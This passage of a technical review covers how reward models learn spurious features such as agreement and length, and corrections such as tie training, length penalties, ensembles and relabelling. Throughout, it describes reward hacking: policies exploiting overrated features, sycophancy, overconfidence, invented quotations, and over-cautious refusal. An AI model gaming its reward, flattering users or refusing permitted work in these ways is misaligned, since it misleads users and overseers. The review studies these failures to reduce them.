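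If $\mu_s$ is 0.3 instead, the weights are about 0.06 for accuracy and 0.56 for agreement, a ratio of one to nine. Moya and colleagues describe the correlation route as weight leaking from core features to spurious ones. When agreement and accuracy are positively correlated, however, this leak makes the weight on agreement smaller or negative. In this example, sycophancy arises only if $\mu_s$ is above $\rho\mu_c=0.12$, meaning that annotators favoured agreement more than its correlation with accuracy explains.

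### Why more data of the same kind does not help

The weights depend only on $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, which describe the data source. Collecting more pairs from that source improves the estimates of both, so the learned weights get closer to 0.06 and 0.56.

These weights do no harm while the relation between agreement and quality stays the same. In the training data, the chosen answer scores about 0.18 points higher than the rejected one on average (0.06 × 0.2 + 0.56 × 0.3). If the better answers in use agree with the user less than the worse ones, by 0.3 on average, perhaps because more users are asking about their own mistakes, the gap becomes −0.16 and the model scores the worse answer higher on average.

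Moya and colleagues split the loss in performance into two parts. One comes from estimating the weights on a finite sample and shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of pairs. The other comes from the difference between the best weights for the training data and the best weights for the new data, and it stays the same however large the sample is. In one of their simulations with a linear model, they increased the training set from 200 to 50,000 pairs. Accuracy on familiar data rose slightly, while accuracy on data with the spurious correlation reversed stayed just below chance.

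### When the spurious weight should be zero

A textbook result seems to contradict this theory. If annotators choose according to a Bradley–Terry model whose scores depend only on core features, a reward model of the same form, trained on unlimited and varied data, gives spurious features zero weight. This happens because the average logistic loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The annotators' own weights achieve this, and no other weights do if no feature can be computed from the others.

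Both results are correct, and the example shows how they fit together. If annotators use weights $w^*$ and the scores are small, answer A wins a pair with feature difference $\delta$ with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac14 w^{*\top}\delta$. Averaging the difference between winner and loser over all pairs gives

$$\mu=\tfrac12\,\Sigma\,w^*$$

With a weight of 0.4 on accuracy and zero on agreement, $\mu_c$ is 0.2 and $\mu_s$ is 0.12. The two routes then cancel exactly, so $\mu_s-\rho\mu_c$ is zero.

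This is consistent with the theorem by Moya and colleagues, which proves that the spurious weight is nonzero "generically", meaning for all values of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ except a vanishingly small set where the routes cancel. Their theorem lets $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ take any values, whereas the Bradley–Terry assumption restricts them to that small set. The difference therefore comes from assuming correct specification, which means that the annotators' choice probabilities are a logistic function of a weighted sum of core features and that the model has those features. Moya and colleagues say explicitly that their theory does not require this assumption.

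Real preference data can violate it in several ways. In the simplest case, annotators reward agreement for its own sake, as they did with length in the invented example of hard pairs. With unlimited data, the model then learns exactly what the annotators preferred, including their preference for agreement. Some simulations by Moya and colleagues are of this kind, because the simulated annotators used the spurious features as well as the core ones.

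The reward model may also be able to judge accuracy, the core feature, only roughly. Agreement with the user then provides extra information about which answer is accurate, so the best predictor uses it. This is likely when the model cannot check facts.

The training data may vary too little to separate a spurious feature from a core one. In another simulation, Moya and colleagues gave the spurious feature a true weight of zero, but it differed within a pair only when one core feature differed by the same amount. Such data determine only the sum of the two weights. Gradient descent starting from zero splits that sum equally, so the spurious feature gets half of the core feature's true weight of 0.1, and adding more such pairs doesn't change this.

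Stopping training too early can also leave some weight on agreement. The first step moves the weights in the direction of $\mu$, which is (0.2, 0.12) in the cancelling example, so agreement initially gets 60 per cent as much weight as accuracy. Under the small-score formula, the weight on agreement rises to about 0.09, by which point the weight on accuracy is 0.24, and then falls back to zero. Moya and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall when they trained on simulated annotators who used only core features. After 15,000 steps, the spurious weights were still larger than their formula predicts, which they attribute to scores that had grown too large for the approximation.

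The simulation with up to 50,000 pairs is harder to explain because the spurious weight did not disappear, even though the labels also depended only on core features. A limit on the size of the weights may have contributed, because it favours spreading weight over correlated features. The paper also leaves open whether the spurious features followed the core features or the recorded choices. If they followed the recorded choices, they would contain information about the choice that the core features lack, just as a warning notice added to every flagged forum comment shows that the comment was flagged.

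### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose a correction they call tie training. A developer adds pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in spurious features, and picks the winner of each pair at random. The loss function stays the same.

Training on pairs of equally good answers with random labels penalises any gap between their scores. Suppose the model scores the more agreeable answer 2 points higher. If the random label marks that answer as better, the residual is 0.12 and pulls the weight on agreement up. If it marks the other answer as better, the residual is 0.88 and pulls the weight down. The average pull is 0.38 downwards. It reaches zero only when the model gives both answers the same score, so training on ties stops lowering the weight at that point. The counterfactual pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, by contrast, can push a feature's weight below zero.

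In the small-score formula, ties add nothing to $\mu$, because the random labels cancel, and nothing to the entries of $\Sigma$ that involve accuracy. They increase only the average square of the difference in agreement. Suppose ties make up half of the training data and differ in agreement as much as ordinary pairs do. Then

$$w=2\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.3\\0.3&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0.1\\ \mu_s/2\end{pmatrix}$$

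The table gives the resulting weights for the three values of $\mu_s$ used so far.

| $\mu_s$ | Accuracy, no ties | Agreement, no ties | Accuracy, with ties | Agreement, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | −0.375 | 0.488 | −0.146 |
| 0.12 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.063 | 0.563 | 0.268 | 0.220 |

Ties cut the weight on agreement by 61 per cent, whether that weight was positive or negative. They also move the weight on accuracy towards 0.4, the value the model would learn from accuracy alone. In the last row, the weight on accuracy more than quadruples. If the link between agreement and quality then reversed, the average gap would be about −0.01 instead of −0.16. More ties would bring the weight on agreement closer to zero, but the model still needs ordinary pairs to learn to reward accuracy.

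With several spurious features, the proof needs an additional condition, because badly chosen ties could increase the model's reliance on some of them. The two answers in a tie do not have to be exactly equal in core features. In a simulation where they differed slightly in core features but far more in spurious ones, the weights on the spurious features still fell sharply.

Developers can collect ties by letting annotators mark two answers as equally good. If they suspect a particular feature, they can rewrite an answer to change only that feature. Moya and colleagues also suggest comparing answers across prompts, as RRM does, to cover features nobody has thought of. RRM did about as well without its ties, but this is only weak evidence against ties between two good answers, because RRM's ties paired two off-topic answers, which may be too different from the pairs that matter.

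### Results on neural networks and a language model

Moya and colleagues next trained a small neural network on artificial data in which a hidden quality determined the preferences. A fixed random network mixed the core and spurious features, so the trained network did not receive them as separate inputs. They compared accuracy on pairs where the spurious features favoured the better answer with accuracy on pairs where they favoured the worse one. The difference was about 70 percentage points without ties and about 45 when a quarter of the data were ties.

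On test data with the correlation reversed, the network trained without ties was right about 25 per cent of the time with anywhere from 2,000 to 128,000 training pairs. Adding ties raised accuracy to about 70 per cent on large training sets but made little difference on small ones.

The settings suggest why more data did not help. Each core feature was the hidden quality plus noise that varied as much as the quality itself, while one spurious feature followed the quality almost without noise. The spurious feature was therefore the better measure of quality in the training data, and using it helped the network predict preferences. The textbook result does not apply when core features are measured this badly.

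Moya and colleagues used DPO to train the language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on 5,000 invented choices between two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Street number, building age, lobby size and number of employees were spurious features, which did not affect quality but correlated with it almost perfectly in training. The researchers added ties, which were pairs of hotels of nearly equal quality, until they made up 30 per cent of the enlarged dataset. In one version, a randomly chosen hotel in each tie had the best spurious features and the other had the worst. In the other version, the spurious features still followed the small difference in quality.

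| Training data | Correlation as in training | No correlation | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With ties that follow quality | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

High-contrast ties raised accuracy on the reversed data by 22.5 points without lowering it on familiar data. But more than half of that gain, 12.7 points, also appeared with the other kind of tie, as did almost all of the gain on data without the correlation. Moya and colleagues attribute these shared gains to random labels and small differences in quality acting as weak regularisation. The models trained with ties also had more data in total, and the experiment did not test adding the same number of ordinary pairs instead. The ten-point difference between the two kinds of tie is therefore the clearest evidence for the mechanism.

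A small share of ties gave much of the benefit. When Moya and colleagues varied the share of high-contrast ties, accuracy on reversed data rose from 64.1 per cent with none to about 75.5 per cent with a 10 per cent share and 86.4 per cent with a 50 per cent share.

All these data are artificial, and none test agreement with a user. The hotels have a known quality and a short list of irrelevant features. In a conversation, agreement may be part of a good answer when the user is right, so a developer can't reverse it while keeping everything else the same. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested the method on natural preference data.

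### Which ties help most

A tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore looked for a way to choose a small number of useful ties from a large pool. They first trained a model on the original preferences. They then took the preferred answer from an ordinary pair and changed its spurious features with a known transformation, which gave two answers of about equal quality.

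They measure reliance by the average square of what the spurious features contribute to the gap between two scores. For a log-linear policy, adding tie $j$ with a small weight reduces this quantity in proportion to

$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{m_j}{2}\right)a_j$$

where $m_j$ is the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. The factor $\tanh(m_j/2)$ measures how strongly the tie pushes on the weights. The factor $a_j$ measures whether the push reduces overall reliance once the other weights have adjusted. If the two factors have opposite signs, the tie increases reliance, for example because the model shifts weight to a related spurious feature. For small additions, the best set of a given size consists of the ties with the largest predicted reductions.

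Computing $a_j$ is expensive for a neural network because it depends on the curvature of the loss. The gap $m_j$ needs only the scores of the two answers. Moya, Matlia and colleagues prove that if the differences between tied answers follow a bell curve with the same pattern of variation as in the ordinary data, the expected reduction is proportional to

$$m_j\tanh\!\left(\frac{m_j}{2}\right)$$

By this formula, a tie helps more when the model scores its two answers further apart. A tie with a gap of 2 points helps about 76 times as much as one with a gap of 0.2, so a developer can choose the ties with the largest gaps. Moya, Matlia and colleagues report that in tests on linear models, neural networks and language models, selected ties reduced reliance about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ones.

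The rule could backfire if some pairs treated as ties are not equal in quality. A model may score two answers very differently because one contains a mistake that the judge missed. Choosing the pairs with the largest score gaps would pick out these cases, and random labels would then teach the model to ignore the mistake. The known transformation reduces this risk, but ties collected from annotators would lack that protection.

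### Who decides that two answers are equal

Some datasets already contain pairs of equally correct answers in which one is labeled as worse. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) train a model to answer questions about new documents, using a reference answer as the chosen one and the model's own answer as the rejected one. About two-thirds of the model's own answers agreed with the reference on the facts and differed only in style. Ordinary DPO lowered the probability of these correct answers and did not improve accuracy.

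Yamamoto and Kawahara use another language model to find pairs that differ only in style, then reverse their labels. If a share $p$ of the pairs differ in facts, each reversed pair gets the weight $p/(1-p)$. With two factual pairs and three style-only pairs, the weight is 2/3, and the effects on style add up to 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0. Accuracy improved after this change.

However, the pulls cancel only at the start of training. Suppose the chosen answer always has the reference style in the factual pairs and never has it in the reversed pairs. A model trained long enough could then reduce its loss further by penalising that style and giving more weight to facts. Random labels leave some pull towards style at the start, but in this example the best final weight on style is zero. Yamamoto and Kawahara limit training, partly to keep the model close to its starting point.

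Both methods depend on somebody judging correctly that two answers are equally good. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that true quality is hidden and that developers have to estimate it from noisy human feedback or imperfect reward models. A biased judge would pass the bias on. Suppose the judge treats agreement as worth 0.3 units of accuracy. When the judge calls two answers equal, the one that agrees with the user is then 0.3 units less accurate, and training on the tie pushes the model towards

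$$w_s-0.3\,w_c=0$$

The ties therefore move the weight on agreement towards 30 per cent of the weight on accuracy. That would be a large improvement for the model that weighted agreement nine times as heavily as accuracy, but it would add sycophancy to a model that had none.

In an online discussion of the paper, a reader argued that annotators label most data quickly, so an answer can win because it looks good at first glance. A more careful judgement would follow real quality more closely but might share many of the same errors, and developers can identify ties only with the best judgement they have. The authors agreed that training on ties cannot take a model beyond that judgement, but replied that it would still reduce the weight on features that mislead only the quick judgement. They added that the method addresses models that learn the wrong pattern from correct labels, and does not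 correct the labels themselves.

The ratings OpenAI added for GPT-4o would therefore be a poor source of ties, or pairs of answers judged equally good. A user who likes agreement would rate a disagreeing answer as equal to an agreeing one only if it were better in some other way, so training on that pair would preserve the preference for agreement. A developer would need judges who don't hold the user's belief and who, on questions of fact, know the answer.

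## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Correcting one bias in a reward model can make the policy trained on it worse, even if the reward model passes its tests. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted points for length from a reward model's scores. The resulting policy's answers were shorter, but they were wrong on more factual questions and expressed slightly more confidence. Tests can miss such problems because developers run them on a fixed collection of answers, whereas training a policy produces new ones.

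### How training changes the answers

In policy training, developers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more probable the policy's answers have become. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $R$ the reward, the best policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

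*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this shift as exponential tilting. Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting model's answers has an odd style that the reward model overrates by 4 points, and all other answers score the same. The style's share of answers rises to 5 per cent at $\beta=1$ and 75 per cent at $\beta=0.5$. Preference pairs drawn from the starting model would hardly ever contain this style, so the training data provide little evidence about its score, even though that score now determines most of what the policy writes.

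An early measurement of the damage comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Over-optimization means that further training against a reward model lowers true quality. Measuring this with people would have taken a very large number of labels, so a "gold-standard" reward model stood in for them. It labelled the data for smaller experiments' reward models, and the team then trained policies on those models and scored the answers with the gold one. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

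$$R_{\text{gold}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\gamma\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ depend on the reward model's size and training data. The gold score rises, peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\gamma-1}$ and then falls. By $d=e^{\alpha/\gamma}$, about 2.7 times as far from the start, the whole gain has gone.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods, and the formula fitted them too, with GPT-4's comparisons as the measure of quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study found no explicit law for the amount of preference data, so a developer cannot calculate from it how many extra labels would postpone the decline.

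The two scores can diverge without true quality falling. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, the training reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Answers grew by 87 words on average, and many reached the length limit.

### The training experiment

Lamparth and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used the eight-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork V2 as the reward model. They trained with GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each prompt (four here) and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. The reward was

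$$R = R_{\text{Skywork}}-\lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8. They trained four policies for each value, using different random seeds, and stopped after 600 steps.

They then gave each policy 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test with free-form answers, and asked for the probability that each answer was right. They also used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The AUC in the last row is the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one.

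| | Before training | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. At $\lambda=8$ the changes in the last four rows were statistically significant, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy was wide, from 29 to 52 per cent. At $\lambda=4$ the changes were at or near the threshold for significance.

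"Overconfident" is accurate but slightly misleading, because the penalty mainly lowered the policy's accuracy rather than raising its confidence. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without a penalty and by 43 points at $\lambda=8$. Of that 19-point increase, 15 points came from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence.

Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's tendency to score confident answers higher. Fein and colleagues had already found that a hedging phrase lowers reward models' scores, and Jixuan Leng and colleagues reported in 2025 that reward models score the same answer higher when it comes with a higher stated confidence. But the experiment did not test whether the reward model scored the trained policies' answers higher for being confident. The length penalty also discourages hedging, because a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure, but I think"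 takes about ten tokens, which lowers the score by 0.8 points at $\lambda=8$. A reward model whose scores don't depend on confidence could therefore have produced a similar result.

Neither explanation accounts fully for the lost accuracy. The penalised policies may have refused more questions, which would presumably count as wrong answers. Lamparth and colleagues think this unlikely but did not measure it. When Yuchun Miao and colleagues re-tested a similar length penalty on three other models in 2025, the remaining fault they identified was over-cautious refusal.

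The penalty may also have been larger than the bias it was meant to remove. Without it, answers grew by only 12 tokens during training, though a 256-token limit may have limited this growth. With the penalty at $\lambda=8$, answers ended up 22 tokens shorter than before training. The penalty's size was fixed in advance rather than estimated from the reward model's reliance on length. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a strong length penalty can do hidden damage, but weaker evidence about a correction matched to the bias. It also covers only one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

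### Removing a coefficient

The paper's theory describes a correction that does match the bias. Let $\Phi$ be the list of an answer's measured features, such as length and confidence. The linear reliance of a score $R$ on these features is

$$g=\left(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\right)^{-1}\mathbb{E}[\Phi R]$$

with averages taken over a fixed set of test answers. If each feature is measured from its own average, this is an ordinary linear regression of the score on the features. The coefficient $g_i$ gives the change in score for one extra unit of feature $i$ when the other listed features stay the same.

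To correct for feature $i$, a developer subtracts $g_i\phi_i$ from every score, where $\phi_i$ is the feature's value. Repeating the regression on the same answers then gives that feature a coefficient of exactly zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged, so a test of the corrected feature on these answers always passes.

The coefficient can be different on other answers. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points per 100 tokens up to a length of 200 tokens and nothing after that, and the test answers are spread evenly between 100 and 300 tokens. The best-fitting straight line has a slope of 1 point per 100 tokens. After the developer subtracts that line, the score still rises by 1 point per 100 tokens below 200 tokens and falls at the same rate above. These slopes cancel across the test answers, but a policy that writes answers of 100 to 200 tokens still scores higher for longer ones, and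 one that writes answers of 200 to 300 tokens scores higher for shorter ones.

A correction can have side effects even if the score is exactly linear and its coefficients are the same everywhere. Suppose the features of the starting model's answers follow a bell curve with covariances $\Sigma$, and the score is a weighted sum of them with weights $c$. Exponential tilting then moves the features' averages from zero to $\Sigma c/\beta$. If length is feature 1 and had weight $a$, removing that weight changes the average of feature $j$ by

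$$-\frac{\Sigma_{j1}\,a}{\beta}$$

This formula does not include the reward model's weight on feature $j$. If the starting model's shorter answers tend to be more confident, removing a reward for length raises confidence, whether or not the reward model rewards confidence. In the linear case, the correlation between the features is enough to explain this increase, although the paper describes it as pressure "redirected" onto another feature.

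Such correlations exist in real answers. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict. Other readers had judged these people to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt, so a length penalty could also favour sycophancy. In the training experiment, however, policies trained with a penalty did not give in to a user's objections significantly more often.

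### Different outcomes with identical test scores

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by how true quality and the other spurious features change after a policy is trained. The table adapts the example in their proof. The score is the sum of length, confidence and quality, each with a standard deviation of 1. The correction removes length, and $\beta$ is 1. The rows differ only in how length correlates with the other two features in the starting model's answers.

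| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

Suppose the developer checks all five cases on one set of test answers. The answers, their features, their true quality and their scores before and after correction are the same in every case. Ranking accuracy, linear reliance and every other statistic computed from them are therefore also the same, although the correction helps in two cases and does harm in two. The statistics would still be the same across cases if the test set had more features or questions.

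The proof depends on the starting model changing while the test answers stay the same. If the test answers come from the starting model and $\beta$ is known, a developer can weight each answer by $e^{R/\beta}$ to estimate what the trained policy will do. This estimate is poor when the trained policy writes answers that the starting model rarely produces. In the overrated-style example, a sample of 500 answers has a 61 per cent chance of containing none in that style.

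Despite the theorem, test accuracy is still a useful guide, though it cannot guarantee that a particular correction works. Lamparth and colleagues report that Xueru Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on labels with varying amounts of noise, then optimised a policy against each. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the policies' results when the reward model picked the best of several answers, and 0.61 after reinforcement learning.

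A second theorem states that one can tell the outcomes apart by measuring only quality and the other spurious features on the policies trained before and after correction. This follows almost directly from the definitions, which use those quantities. The hard part in practice is measuring true quality. The training experiment used TriviaQA accuracy as its measure.

The definition of substitution covers any change in another spurious feature, including a decrease, although the name suggests that a second bias replaces the first. In the original proof, length and the second spurious feature are positively correlated, so that feature's average falls from 1.5 to 1 in the case labelled substitution. Quality also falls, but no second bias grows. The table reverses the sign of the correlation, which doesn't affect the argument.

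### Published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two length corrections on five reward models to see whether the gap between test answers and optimised answers matters for existing methods. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers from a small language model. The first correction, by Zeyu Huang and colleagues, estimates how score changes with length and subtracts that trend. With all AlpacaEval prompts pooled, it cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

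But a reward model used to pick the best answer compares only answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and the correlation was now negative for most of the reward models. The length-adjusted win rate against the uncorrected reward model was significantly below 50 per cent for two reward models and above it for two, in each case by less than two percentage points. On mathematics problems, one reward model's accuracy fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent.

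The other method, which removes a direction from the reward model's activations, reduced the within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval for all five reward models and improved the win rate for four. Lamparth and Fein helped develop that method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough to establish success by the paper's standard:

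- In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. Two of these are the methods above, and the evidence against them comes from the re-test.
- Twelve measured the trained or selected answers and reported better quality, but did not report changes in a stated list of other spurious features.
- The remaining thirteen did not measure the effect on the quality of a policy's answers.

None of the 30 works measured confidence in the policy's answers. This supports the claim that researchers have not been looking for substitution, but it does not show that substitution is common. The twelve works that found better answers may well have succeeded, perhaps with side effects, unless the judges they relied on shared the bias. The paper also introduced this standard itself, so earlier work could hardly have been designed to meet it.

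### Ensembles, averaged weights and new labels

Some remedies aim to make the reward model more reliable on unfamiliar answers, whichever feature it misjudges. One is an ensemble, which scores each answer with several reward models and uses the average or lowest score. *CriticHack* (2026), a paper on training robots, describes ensembles as support for conservative optimization when feedback is uncertain. If one of five reward models overrates an answer by 3 points and the others are right, the average is 0.6 points too high and the lowest score is correct. If all five overrate a confident answer by 0.5 points, both the average and the lowest score are 0.5 points too high.

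Shared errors of this kind are common, since reward models often learn from the same preference data. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward errors but did not eliminate it, because the members made similar mistakes. Ensembles of reward models built from separately pretrained language models worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in their later training. However, pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, and it would not remove a bias in the labels.

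WARM, which Alexandre Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages the weights of several reward models instead of their scores. This works when all the models started from the same pretrained model, and the result takes no more compute to run than a single reward model. If the models differed only in their last layer, averaging the weights would give the same scores as averaging the outputs, so any weight they all shared would stay the same. In deeper networks the two methods differ, and Ramé and colleagues found that averaged weights reproduced fewer memorised label errors. WARM is therefore better suited to random label noise than to a preference that most annotators share.

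New labels on the policy's own answers address the shift more directly. The invented reward model described earlier adds 0.2 points for each "thank you", so it scores an answer with thirty of them 5.8 points higher than an equally good answer with one. If an annotator picks the plainer answer, the residual is almost 1, because the model gave that choice a probability of 0.3 per cent, and the correction is large. The original pairs could not provide this correction because none of them contained an answer with thirty "thank you"s.

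After the update, the policy can learn to exploit another feature that the reward model overrates. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimization, but the gains shrink with each round. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes continuously adapting the reward model to the policy's internal activations as they change. One of its examples is a reward model that learned to give apologies high scores.

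Relabelling also depends on annotators noticing the problem. Tom Hosking and colleagues found that people are less likely to spot factual errors in more assertive answers. If annotators compare the overconfident policy's answers without checking the facts, their labels could strengthen the bias.

### Testing with more than one starting model

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction to a reward model by checking the answers it leads to. A developer should use the corrected model to pick the best of several answers or to train a policy briefly, with at least two starting models of different origins. The developer should track length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality, and the judge of quality should not use the same criteria as the reward model. This test can show that a correction has failed, but unlike ensembles or new labels, it does not fix the reward model.

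They also advise reporting how widely the scores vary before and after correction. Halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as doubling $\beta$. In the example of the overrated style, halving the scores at $\beta=0.5$ would reduce the style's share from 75 to 5 per cent. A developer who overlooked the change in scale might credit the correction itself with the improvement.

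If quality falls, the developer should try weaker corrections. An improvement at half strength would show that the full correction was too large. If no strength helps, the feature probably carried real information about quality. In the training experiment, the weaker penalty did not improve TriviaQA accuracy either, but penalties below 4 remain untested.

Doing this with full training runs takes a lot of compute. Testing one correction on two starting models, with and without the correction and with four seeds each, requires sixteen runs. Picking the best of several answers takes much less compute, but it stays closer to the starting model and may miss failures that appear only after long training. The paper's training experiment used a single starting model.

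Testing is also limited by the choice of features to track. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of the same Skywork reward model by Zifan Wang, Iván Arcuschin and Arthur Conmy, which found ten attributes that the model rewarded but that a stronger language model judged to make responses worse. One was a fabricated quotation attributed to a named official. A policy that learned to invent quotations could pass a test that tracked only length, confidence and sycophancy, unless the judge of quality checked the quotations.
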